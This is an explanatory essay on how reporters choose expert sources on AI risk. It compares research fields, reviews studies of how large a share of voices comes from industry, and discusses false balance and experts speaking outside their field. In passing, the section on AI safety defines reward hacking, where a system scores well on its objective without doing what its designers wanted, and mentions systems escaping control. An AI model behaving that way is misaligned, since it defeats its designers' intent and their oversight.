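# How reporters choose experts on AI risk, and what the choice does to public understanding

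## How reporters find experts, and which fields AI risk belongs to

Reporters who cover the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on expert sources, people they quote or paraphrase because they believe those people know the subject. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) cites a nine-country study from 2013 in which experts made up 26% of sources in online news, 19% in print and 10% on television, across news in general. Reporters probably depend on experts more when they cover AI, since few can test a claim about an AI system themselves. They often use the label "AI experts" for people who build AI systems, people who study how such systems might escape human control, people who defend computers against intruders and people who study discrimination by algorithms. These groups differ in their training and in what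 they would accept as proof.

AI risk involves many fields because the harms are so varied that no one is trained in all of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, into three groups. Malicious use includes fraud, propaganda, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control over a system. Systemic risks include lost jobs and weakened human autonomy. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, but it still leaves out some harms. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2026 edition drops to concentrate on the most capable systems.

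### Four fields and an older one

Machine learning researchers study and build systems that learn from data, which is what most people mean by "AI research". Their main aim is to make a system do a task better, or do a task that no system could do before. They usually have degrees in computer science, mathematics or statistics, and they publish mainly at large conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Their standard evidence is an experiment scored on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks used to compare systems. A benchmark can establish which of two systems does better on those tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use.

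AI safety studies how AI systems could cause serious harm by pursuing unintended goals, escaping control or being misused, and how to prevent that harm. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines more intelligent than people. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned those worries into a technical programme. One of its five problems is reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. Another is scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor.

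What counts as evidence varies more in AI safety than in machine learning. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) divide the research into arguments about possible harms, tests of what present systems do, and methods for making systems less harmful. The claim that capable systems will tend to gather resources whatever their goals belongs to the first group, and it rests on reasoning, with some laboratory illustrations. In contrast, a tester can find out in an afternoon whether a given model will supply instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Safety researchers make both kinds of claim, and a one-line quotation seldom leaves room to explain which kind it is. The field also has no standard qualification, and its members include machine learning engineers, philosophers and policy specialists.

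AI ethics studies who is wronged or disadvantaged by AI systems, through discrimination, surveillance, labour practices and other means. Roytburg and Miller describe it as drawing on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Safety researchers tend to diagnose a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective served. The evidence comes mostly from systems already in use: comparisons of error rates across groups of people, audits of how an agency or employer applies a tool, legal work on who bears responsibility, and accounts from the people affected.

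Safety and ethics researchers seldom write together. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords to class 2,874 as safety only, 2,959 as ethics only and 609 as both. In the network of co-authors, 83.1% of ties joined people on the same side. That figure probably overstates the gap. It matches the separate rates for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) exactly if the network has only two groups, so the authors who had published on both subjects, 51% of the network, seem to have been left out of the calculation or assigned to one side. Still, the two fields are thinly connected, with 5% of the papers accounting for more than 85% of the links between them, so a reporter who phones someone in one field can't count on hearing the other field's view.

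Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data against attackers, including attackers who use AI. It differs from safety in that the harm is intended. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference with a standard example from cryptography. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob repeats the computation when the message arrives. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who can intercept the message, rewrite it and compute a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

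A security specialist begins with an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants it and a weakness the adversary could use. The asset might be the AI model itself, which a thief could copy, or its training data, which a saboteur could corrupt. A working attack is the most persuasive evidence in the field, because one success refutes a claim that a system is secure, even after a hundred failed attempts. This makes security specialists suspicious of average scores. Many learn the trade through a computing degree, and many others learn it in break-in contests called capture-the-flag exercises or in paid work attacking a client's network with permission.

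Researchers disagree about the borders between these fields, most of all about where misuse belongs. If a criminal gets a chatbot to write malicious software, Lin and colleagues would call it a security matter because someone acted with intent. Bengio and colleagues count it under safety, which in their glossary covers harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Bias is just as hard to classify. Lin and colleagues treat a biased medical system as unsafe, though most people who study such bias would say they work in AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should include any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, and they show that many people in the field instead define it by catastrophes from future systems. They say the definition matters to outsiders because where a discipline draws its boundary affects which researchers the public regards as its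 experts.

"Safety" also has an older meaning, from engineering. Engineers were analysing hazards in military technology by the 1940s (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024, *From Silos to Systems*), and two of their early methods are still standard. In failure-mode analysis, they go through a machine part by part and work out how each could fail and with what result. In fault-tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of faults that could produce it. Later engineers extended the analysis to whole systems, including the people who run them and the rules they work under. On this view, an AI model is safe or unsafe only as part of a larger system, such as a hospital, a car or a power station.

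Some people trained in that tradition resent how AI researchers use the word "safety". Roel Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, complains that the newer field mistakes the reliability of a model for the safety of the system around it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning replacing established methods with ill-defined ones, which they think lowers standards for military AI. The complaint is strong for AI in aircraft or weapons, where engineers long ago agreed on what an accident is, but weaker for a general-purpose chatbot. Rismani and colleagues themselves note that the older methods were developed for technologies with a consensus on what is unsafe, such as an aeroplane that could crash. A reporter who asks a university for "a safety expert"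 could get someone from either field, and the two vocabularies have begun to mix. The glossary in Bengio and colleagues includes hazards, safety cases and a hazard-analysis method from system safety.

If a hospital installed an AI system to decide which patients a doctor sees first, a machine learning researcher would ask how often it agrees with experienced doctors on a set of test cases. An AI safety researcher would want to know what it does in situations its designers didn't foresee, and whether it has learned to meet its targets in ways that leave patients worse off. A cybersecurity specialist would try to tamper with it. An ethics researcher would check whether it gives some groups of patients lower priority, and a safety engineer would check whether tired nurses on the night shift trust it too readily. A newspaper could call any of these five people "an AI expert", but none of them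 could easily answer the others' questions.

### How a name reaches the page

Reporters rarely begin by asking which field a question belongs to. J. Scott Brennen and three colleagues interviewed British technology journalists in 2019 for *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a study from the Reuters Institute at Oxford. The journalists talked mostly about time. Finding a new source takes hours and may yield nothing printable, whereas a person who gave a quick and lively answer last month will probably do so again. One journalist said that once you find somebody with "a plausible manner" who speaks well, "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". Reporters at tabloids and online-only outlets also had traffic targets, which pushed them towards topics they knew would draw readers.

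Press offices make finding experts easier. One of the journalists estimated that they received an email mentioning AI every day. Some journalists strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. Universities also have press offices, but many cannot match the effort large technology companies put into theirs.

Reporters watch other outlets so as not to miss a story, and some told the Reuters Institute that they copied quotations from other articles or from press releases. A tabloid reporter described this as "bridging the line with stealing", since the wording was new but someone else had gathered the information. A researcher who appears in one article is thus likely to appear in several, and may have spoken to only one of the reporters. These interviewees all worked in Britain, three years before the release of ChatGPT led many reporters to cover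 AI for the first time. Reporters have probably not had more time to look for new sources since then, given the rush to cover AI.

Research on other subjects and countries has found similar patterns. According to Time's summary of work by the German communication researcher Melanie Leidecker-Sandmann and her colleagues, reporters choose scientists partly because they are nearby, available at short notice, articulate and willing to state a clear opinion. One of the strongest influences is whether other journalists have used the same person before. Erik Albæk, a Danish political scientist, found that reporters sometimes start with a conclusion and need an expert to legitimise it; if the first declines, they can try another. At other times the expert changes the reporter's mind about what the story is. Albæk and his colleagues also counted researchers in Danish newspapers between 1961 and 2001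 and found a seven-fold increase. Over the same period, researchers went from explaining their own results to commenting on current events. This matters for AI because researchers commenting on the news can end up discussing topics far from anything they have studied.

Editors put up with such a loose procedure partly because quoting a source spares the reporter from deciding whether a claim is true. The media scholar Matt Carlson points out that a quotation serves as a kind of evidence, and that the source who makes the assertion takes on the burden of proving it. The arrangement fails badly when nobody checks the source. In extreme cases, British newspapers have quoted "experts", supplied by public relations firms, who had false credentials, sent answers written by AI or did not exist. Routine selection can also turn out well. Leidecker-Sandmann's study of German reporting on COVID-19 found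 that journalists tended to pick scientists with high expertise in the disease, although earlier research had generally found a poor match between scientific standing and media appearances.

### What kind of expert

People can be experts in different ways, and job titles are a poor guide to which. Media researchers now apply to AI a distinction that the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans proposed between contributory and interactional experts. Contributory experts can do the work of a field, while interactional experts can't but have spent enough time among those who do to follow the work in detail and discuss it competently. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes interactional expertise at length. A good specialist journalist has it, as does a lawyer who has spent ten years on software cases.

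In *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026) adapted the scheme to study German newspaper coverage of systems like ChatGPT. They split contributory expertise in two. Epistemic experts produce or explain knowledge about how the systems work and what their limits are. Their example is Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI and machine learning in Darmstadt. Performative experts have the skill to build the systems, whether or not they can explain them. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a software engineer who belonged to the Google team behind the chatbot LaMDA. Being a performative expert doesn't guarantee that a person is right about the systems. Lemoine became famous in 2022 for saying that LaMDA was sentient, which few of his colleagues believed.

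Interactional experts on AI also come in two kinds. Some report on the technology and have long experience of it, such as John Thornhill, the innovation editor of the *Financial Times*. Others judge its consequences, such as Sandra Wachter, who studies the regulation and ethics of AI at the Oxford Internet Institute. Lüders and colleagues called this second kind "ethical" expertise in an earlier manuscript, then widened it to "evaluating" expertise in the published version to include law, social science and psychology. This work has no standard qualification, and people come to it from universities, advisory boards, journalism and even the theatre. Politicians and ordinary users fall outside all of these categories, but reporters may also consult them, and they may know things worth printing.

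The scheme improves on the usual practice of counting only professors as experts, but it has two weaknesses for the study of AI risk. First, Lüders and colleagues could not measure what people knew, so they inferred the type of expertise from what a person mostly talked about in the article and the part of society the person came from. A confident amateur and a real authority might therefore receive the same code. Second, the categories describe a person's relation to text-generating AI, and none is specific to AI safety or cybersecurity. The researchers narrowed the subject on purpose, reasoning that an expert on robots need not be an expert on chatbots. By the same reasoning, someone who can build a language model may have no expertise in computer security, or only interactional expertise.

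### False balance

False balance means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence, or the relevant experts, strongly favour one. Time distinguishes two forms. In one, a reporter sets experts against people who are not experts on the matter, such as celebrities or scientists speaking outside their own area. In the other, both speakers are experts, but the story makes them look more evenly matched than the evidence allows. For years, tobacco companies supplied experts who called the dangers of smoking unproven, knowing that reporters would feel bound to quote them beside the doctors. The same thing happened later with climate change. Reporters may create false balance because they sincerely want to be fair or because they cannot judge the evidence; some critics suspect they fear looking biased. To identify false balance, someone must first know which way the evidence or the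 relevant experts lean. That was clear for smoking, but Bengio and colleagues report that their own contributors differ on how fast AI will improve and how severe its risks may become. Who counts as a relevant expert on AI also depends on which of the fields above the question belongs to.

### The views in dispute

People who have studied or complained about this practice disagree about what is wrong with it and whether much is wrong at all. Some of the following views are compatible.

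- Companies supply too many of the voices. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, writes that reporting "tends to be led by industry sources" and often takes their claims at face value.
- Reporters let authority in one field stand in for authority in another, as when a celebrated builder of AI systems pronounces on employment or war. Philosophers call the speaker's side of this epistemic trespassing.
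- Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity get the wrong amount of room. Many in AI ethics think they get too much, at the expense of people whom AI is harming now; others think that reporters still treat a grave danger as a curiosity.
- Quoting both sides misleads readers about where the evidence or the experts stand.
- Present practice is mostly sound. Reporters usually find people who know the subject, and on a question that divides the experts themselves, quoting several of them is simply accurate.

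## Whether technology companies supply too many of the voices

People who make the first complaint say technology companies pay for the research, hire the researchers and run the press offices, so a reporter on deadline hears about AI mainly from people whose employers sell it. The companies' view of the risks then becomes the default, they argue, and everyone else has to argue against it. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, wrote that British coverage "frequently amplifies self-interested assertions of AI's value and potential". They added that the coverage treats AI mostly as a private commercial concern, which makes public action seem irrelevant.

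Roth (2026), in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, looks more at the roles people play in a story than at how many of them work for companies. His example is Elon Musk's lawsuit against his former business partner Sam Altman and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Roth argues that reporters covered the trial as a contest between members of an elite, with the public as bystanders who could start using AI or get left behind. Lüders and colleagues noticed something similar in a remark by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that AI is more profound than electricity or fire. In their reading, Pichai was presenting AI, which his own company was developing, as a project of all humanity.

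Counting speakers can show what share of them come from technology companies, but not whether that share is too large, since nobody has worked out what the right share would be. The engineers who built a system often know things about it that no outsider can find out, and a reporter who never called them would serve readers badly. None of the counts below measures research funding, so a professor whose laboratory runs on a company grant would probably appear in most of them as an independent academic.

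### Britain and America before ChatGPT

The phrase "industry-led" dates from 2018, when Brennen and his colleagues analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Industry supplied 33% of the unique sources and universities 17%. Industry sources outnumbered government sources six to one, and most were chief executives or other senior managers, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release about the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, from running shoes to brain preservation, and one article in eight mentioned Musk.

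Industry supplied a third of the sources, more than any other group but well short of a majority. Academics and government together supplied a little over a fifth, so almost half the sources came from outside these three groups. The case for calling the debate "industry-led" therefore depends at least as much on what the stories were about as on who spoke in them. The press release describes the 33% as a share of articles, but in later summaries the researchers describe it as a share of unique sources.

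In 2019 the Reuters Institute team asked which academics get into the news. They used Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, to find the 150 most cited AI specialists with university email addresses in each of Britain and the United States. They counted how often 34 British and 80 American news outlets had mentioned each of the 300 academics between September 1980 and September 2019. Forty-nine of the academics, or 16%, had an industry affiliation. Those 49 received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations.

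The 49 scholars with industry ties received 64.8% of all the mentions, an average of about 1.32% each. The other 251 shared 35.2%, or about 0.14% each. A scholar with industry ties therefore got roughly nine times as many mentions on average as one without. The ratio was about 8.5 in Britain and 10.7 in the United States. For citations, the overall ratio was only 1.15, so academic standing, at least as measured by citations, can't account for the gap in mentions.

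The team also fitted a regression, which produced much larger ratios. They used a negative binomial model, which suits counts where most people have none and a few have very many. It estimated that scholars with industry ties could expect 34.6 times as many mentions in Britain, and 20.6 times as many in the United States, as scholars without such ties but with the same citations, career length, field and gender. In principle, controlling for these differences makes the comparison fairer than the simple division.

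The estimates are imprecise. The team warned of "a large degree of uncertainty" but gave no range alongside the two figures. These models work on a logarithmic scale, so a modest error becomes a large one when the result is converted back into a multiple. A multiple of 34.6 corresponds to a coefficient of about 3.5. If the standard error of that coefficient were 0.5 (a figure chosen only for illustration), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13 times to about 92 times. Simple division also shows a wider gap in the United States than in Britain, while the regression shows the reverse. "About nine times" is the safer figure to remember, as long as it's taken to describe these 300 people.

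Much of the uncertainty arises because a few people receive most of the mentions. Twelve of the 300 scholars had more than 30 mentions each and together received 64.1% of the total. Nine of the twelve had strong industry ties, and two were philosophers. More than half of the 300 had never appeared in the news. One or two celebrities can therefore shift any average. For example, the eight women in the American sample received 11.4% of the American mentions, while the ten women in the British sample received 1.4% of the British ones.

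The study also cannot establish that industry ties bring fame. Companies were recruiting prominent academics at the time, often through joint posts that let them keep their university positions, and had good reason to want people who were already well known. One British journalist complained to the team that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind", Google's AI laboratory. The mentions went back to 1980, so some of them presumably predate the industry job. To find out whether the job increased a scholar's mentions, someone would have to compare the mentions before and after the hiring. The team acknowledged this problem, and also that nobody knew whether a company post changed what researchers said in public.

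### American and German newspapers after ChatGPT

Coverage of AI grew so quickly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 that the older figures are now mainly of historical interest. The highest company share in any count of people quoted since then comes from a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in these articles worked in the commercial technology industry. Of everyone the articles mentioned, quoted or not, 61% worked in commercial technology and 3.5% for civil society organisations.

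Barakat also looked at how the paper introduced its speakers. Several articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". She argues that "outside" implies the real experts are inside the companies. But one example is weak evidence of a habit, and "outside" may just mean independent of the company in the story, which counts in the professor's favour. She is more persuasive when she observes that the paper usually asked company insiders what a technology could do, while academics and campaigners tended to appear as sceptics. One passage didn't name them, referring only to "civil society groups and academics" who warn about jobs, disinformation and elections.

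The 67% figure calls for some caution because Barakat doesn't say how many articles she sampled. It also counts people who were part of the news along with people whom reporters consulted for their knowledge. One article in the sample covered a lawsuit by X, Musk's social network, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online abuse. A newspaper has to give the company's side of a story like that, which raises the industry share even though no one chose an expert.

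The German figures look quite different. In the manuscript of their study, Lüders and colleagues examined 905 articles about text-generating AI, published in ten newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. They found 1,247 speakers who commented on the systems, counting a person again for each new article. Business supplied 30.07% of them (375) and science 29.83% (372), while politicians made up about 12%. Few people appeared more than once, and the most frequent, Musk and Altman, appeared only 33 and 32 times. The researchers concluded that business did not dominate the German debate.

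The business category in that near tie included anyone from a profit-making organisation, so the head of an insurance company who had tried ChatGPT would count alongside an engineer from OpenAI. Between July and September 2023, more than half of the businesspeople spoke as users of the technology or as people it affected. The manuscript separately lists 241 speakers from AI or software companies who had developers' expertise. They make up 19% of all 1,247 speakers, which suggests that the industry building these systems supplied about one speaker in five.

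Lüders and colleagues then narrowed the group to about 730 speakers they could class as experts. Some 41% of these offered developers' know-how, 20% offered scientific knowledge of how the systems work and where they fail, and 25% assessed the consequences for society. Almost all of those with scientific knowledge were scientists, but scientists made up only about half of those who assessed consequences. The rest of that group included campaigners, consumer advocates and the novelist John Grisham. Overall, scientists appeared as often as businesspeople, but many of the scientists discussed ethics or education. On how the technology works, German readers heard from about two people with developers' know-how for every one with scientific knowledge. The German evidence is consistent with this part of the complaint, as is what Barakat noticed in New York.

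It holds, with some qualifications. A single coder classified the speakers, and a second coder checked the method. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. For the type of expertise, alpha was below 0.8, the level at which researchers usually start to trust a measure, and Lüders and colleagues say that only tentative conclusions are possible. One of their coding rules also inflates the 41% figure for developers' know-how. In their example, the coder would credit Pichai with expertise in development, whatever he had talked about, because he works for Google, which develops AI. The figure therefore partly reflects where speakers work, and it includes executives who may not build anything themselves.

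### Counts for 2025 and 2026

The most recent counts come from CARMA, a media-monitoring firm that advises public relations departments. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* covers 12,000 articles from 2025 in 500 outlets across 37 markets. Chief executives made up 43% of what the firm calls "top commentator groups". Altman received 33% of the attention to individual leaders of the AI industry, Musk 27%, and Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, 4%.

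Chief executives were clearly prominent in 2025, but it isn't clear what they made up 43% of, and it probably wasn't everyone quoted on AI. *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, Middle East AI News' account of the same research, puts chief executives in "more than one in ten articles". If both figures come from the same coding, CARMA recorded only about one commentator for every four articles, and recorded none in most articles. The trade outlet Marketing-Interactive gives the 43% alongside 26% for academics and 20% for regulators, but describes all three as shares of the voices that amplify AI's benefits.

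CARMA repeated the exercise for the first half of 2026, using 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets. Its report, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), found that chief executives were "almost half of all commentator voices". They were the most positive group, while academics were more balanced and often critical. CARMA seems to count the chief executive of any company, because the report discusses at length chief executives who announced layoffs while adopting AI. The share could therefore include a retailer's chief executive explaining job cuts, which is hardly evidence that AI developers control the discussion of AI risk.

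Still, coverage can evidently become less flattering even as company executives keep talking. According to Sanchis, the share of AI coverage that was positive fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026, as stories about cybercrime, lawsuits, job losses and military uses multiplied. Over the same period, chief executives' share of commentators seems to have risen slightly. Executives also don't all say the same things. Sanchis reports that Amodei became much more visible in 2026 after Anthropic clashed with the American government over export controls and military AI, a dispute in which the company was arguing for more caution.

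### Why the counts disagree

The share of voices from industry ranges from under a third to two thirds across these studies, and much of the spread comes from what each team counted. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), for example, recorded whether each article cited anyone from each of several groups. It covered 208 articles with AI as a central topic, published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Company people appeared in 155 articles, experts without a company affiliation in 134, government figures or politicians in 35, former company employees in 32 and activists in 8.

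On these figures, 75% of the articles had a company source, but 64% had an unaffiliated expert, and many had both. Company people account for 43% of the 364 appearances across the five groups. Both the 75% and the 43% are correct, but neither is the share of speakers who came from companies, because an article that quoted four executives and one professor would count once for each group.

How large industry looks also depends on whether a study counts appearances or people. Musk adds 33 to the business total in the German count, but he would add only one in a count of unique people. Because a few company heads appear repeatedly, counting each person once will usually make industry look smaller.

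| Study | Coverage | Unit | Company share | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets, eight months, published 2018 | Unique sources | 33% industry | 17% academia |
| Reuters Institute | 114 British and American outlets, 1980–2019 | News mentions of 300 highly cited academics | 64.8% with industry ties | 35.2% without |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three American newspapers, 2021–22 | Articles with at least one such source | 75% company | 64% unaffiliated experts |
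| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German newspapers and magazines, 2022–24 | Speakers in each article | 30% business | 30% science |
| Barakat | *New York Times*, January–March 2024 | People quoted | 67% commercial technology | 33% everyone else |
| CARMA | 500 outlets in 37 markets, 2025 | "Top commentator groups" | 43% chief executives | Unclear |
| Sanchis | 500 outlets in 45 markets, January–June 2026 | Commentator voices | Almost half chief executives | Unclear |

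A newspaper's country probably matters as well. The largest AI companies are American, so an American newspaper covers them as local employers, litigants and stocks, while a German reporter may find it easier to reach a professor in Darmstadt than a manager in San Francisco. The choice of newspaper has a similar effect within a country. Nearly half of the articles in Vicsek and colleagues' sample came from the *Wall Street Journal*, which focuses on business.

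The answer also depends on the period studied. Lüders and colleagues found that people who had simply used ChatGPT, or felt its effects, were the largest group of speakers in the first months after its release. People with developers' expertise overtook them in April 2023, just after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The conference paper *AI Experts as sources in Dutch Daily newspapers 1950-2024* (2026) covers the longest period, 75 years, in five Dutch newspapers. Its abstract reports a shift in the types of expert the papers used, and in the experts' nationality and gender, but calls the results preliminary and doesn't give the direction of the change.

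Apart from the two CARMA studies, which cover different sets of markets, no two of these studies used the same rules in different countries or at different times. The figures of 33% in 2018, 67% in 2024 and "almost half" in 2026 therefore can't be read as a trend. In every count, company people are the largest group of speakers or tied for the largest, but they are a clear majority only in Barakat's count of people quoted.

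### Whether company voices make for kinder stories

Part of the complaint is that company voices soften the coverage. The best evidence for this again comes from Vicsek and colleagues, who coded each article by whether it dwelt mainly on AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and by whether the people it cited were "invested" in the product under discussion. Invested people included university researchers who were developing the product, as well as company staff. Of the articles that cited only invested people, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 46% of those that also cited others and 12% of those that cited no invested people. Articles that cited only invested people were also almost four times as likely to suggest a brighter future as articles that cited only people who weren't invested.

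The difference is large, but the choice of sources may not have caused it, because reporters choose sources to suit the story. A short piece on a new voice assistant will quote only the company that made it, and will usually be cheerful because the news is a product launch. A piece on wrongful arrests will quote lawyers and campaigners, and would be grim even if it also quoted a company spokesman. Seven of the eight articles that cited activists dwelt mainly on drawbacks, but the reporters may already have been writing about a harm when they chose to cite activists.

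Reporters can also quote a company without believing it. Among the *New York Times* articles that cited only people with a stake in the technology, 38% still focused mainly on its drawbacks, usually because the journalists added their own criticism. At the *Wall Street Journal* the figure was 7%. Counting the people quoted doesn't capture this criticism, so at a paper with knowledgeable reporters the count may be a poor guide to what readers learn.

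Researchers disagree about how flattering AI coverage is. Nielsen cites a Canadian study that found "very few critical voices" in the established media, and a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage. But he also reports that many people in the technology industry complain in private of relentlessly negative stories about killer robots. Most of this research predates ChatGPT.

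A later study by João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of Groningen complicates both positions. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes their analysis of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They reject the claim that journalists systematically hyped AI. The coverage portrayed a running struggle among governments, companies, experts and citizens, and often compared AI to nuclear weapons and climate change. But all three newspapers treated AI's arrival as unavoidable and only its course as open to change. Magalhães argues that this still served the big technology companies, and that reporters arguably should have given more space to people who have long called for radical resistance to how companies develop and deploy AI. If he is right, a newspaper could quote as many critics as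 executives and still favour the companies, if everyone it quoted treated the companies' plans as something people can only adapt to. However, his argument is about framing, and it doesn't establish that the newspapers would have written differently if they had consulted different people.

All of these studies cover AI news in general, most of which isn't about risk. A company's share of the quotations in stories about phones and share prices is weak evidence of who explains the dangers. The closest figures for risk come from Vicsek and colleagues, who had 77 articles that dwelt mainly on costs and 95 that dwelt mainly on benefits. Their percentages imply that company people appeared in 83% of the benefit stories and unaffiliated experts in 61%. In the cost stories, the shares were 61% and 60%. "Costs" included technical shortcomings as well as dangers, and the sample is small and predates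 ChatGPT. Still, in those three newspapers, company people appeared more often than unaffiliated experts mainly in the benefit stories. Activists appeared least often in the cost stories, in 9% of them.

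## Whether authority in one field is borrowed for another

A professor with no ties to any company can still mislead readers if a reporter asks about something the professor has never studied. Journalists are often "surprisingly unclear, even to ourselves" about the standards they use to choose experts, according to the Reuters Institute's *A new vocabulary for journalism's growing problem with expertise*. The problem is probably worst for general reporters, who have no specialist beat and may want an "expert source" mainly to give a story authority, according to the Constructive Institute (2025), a Danish centre for journalism. An eminent person from another field can serve that purpose about as well as a specialist.

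### Why experts misjudge neighbouring fields

The term "epistemic trespassing" comes from the philosopher Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018). He defines trespassers as people who can make good judgments in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack competence. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against nuclear weapons, and later announced that huge doses of vitamin C could cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested these doses and found no such benefit. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science, while manufacturers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign for the vitamin.

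Ballantyne defines a field by its questions, so a field can be much narrower than a university department. Experts in a field have enough of the relevant evidence, and enough skill in interpreting it, to answer the field's questions reliably, though they can still be wrong, as Newton sometimes was. Ballantyne argues that when people call someone an expert on a whole discipline, they are normally describing the person's social standing. "AI expert" is a label of this kind, so readers learn from it that the speaker has a reputation but almost nothing about which questions the speaker could answer.

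Psychologists have found that skills learned on one task often don't transfer to another, so a brilliant scientist may reason poorly about subjects outside their field. In an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, boys fired at an underwater target. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. The two shooting tasks were similar, and people often fail to transfer skills between tasks that differ more. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine didn't recognise the same puzzle when it was presented as a story about warfare. People also apply skills where they don't belong. Researchers gave pupils a set of school maths problems that included a nonsense question, which said that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain is. About three quarters of the pupils answered with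 a number.

A study of historians comes closer to the situation of a scientist in the news. Samuel Wineburg gave professional historians and school students conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first fight of the American Revolution. The historians weighed each witness's viewpoint and motives, and as a group they did better than the students. Specialists in American history did better still. A machine learning researcher who talks about AI safety is probably like the historians from other specialties, better than a layperson and worse than a specialist. Unemployment is much further from that researcher's field.

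Ballantyne adds that people who know little about a subject also tend to lack the knowledge to notice their ignorance, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. He predicts that many experts who trespass on other fields won't realise they are doing so, but he doesn't test this on scientists. Much of the research on whether skills transfer between subjects used schoolchildren or puzzles, so his evidence is suggestive but not strong.

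Crossing into another field can still be reasonable, and Ballantyne considers three defences. The other field may have nothing relevant to teach, which is why people with no training in astrology may dismiss it. The trespasser's own evidence may settle the matter, or the trespasser's skills may carry over. He thinks people can rarely rely on any of these. Showing that a field is worthless takes work, and if anyone had conclusive evidence, the specialists would probably have stopped arguing. Someone whose skills carry over still lacks the other field's evidence and usually has no record of good judgment there.

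Experts can address questions outside their field in more modest ways. Al Mele, a philosopher who works on free will, learned enough of the science to assess neuroscientists' claims that free will is an illusion. Experts can also keep to the part of a question that their own field covers, or speak conditionally ("if the biologists are right, then..."). They can try an answer on a colleague from the other field, which Ballantyne compares to having a right of way over someone's land. He also doesn't object to people investigating a subject they don't know, as long as they don't hold confident opinions about it. Levy and Varley are more permissive in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer.

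### Experts who testify outside their field

Ballantyne is mostly concerned with what experts believe, while Gerken (2023), in *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration*, examines what they tell other people. He uses the term "expert trespassing testimony" for testimony by an expert in one domain about another. In earlier work, he proposed a guideline that speakers should make clear that such a statement isn't expert testimony if their audience is likely to mistake it for that.

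In Gerken's example, a local television station interviews a meteorologist who specialises in the composition of the atmosphere about global warming, and asks her what it will do to marine life. Under the guideline she may answer if she says that the question is outside her expertise. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, accepts that this may be sensible on television but thinks it inadequate in court. He describes the trial of a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat in a guard's face in 1988. A jury convicted the prisoner of attempted murder, although saliva doesn't transmit HIV. Two of the prosecution's three "experts on HIV" were a psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon.

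Satta argues that jurors easily lose track of a disclaimer during hours of testimony and reasonably take a witness's presence on the stand as a sign of expertise. He thinks television is different because no rule confines a guest to her own subject. But viewers and readers can lose track of a disclaimer as easily as jurors can, and newspaper readers may never see it, because a reporter with room for one sentence will probably keep the opinion and cut the words "this isn't my field".

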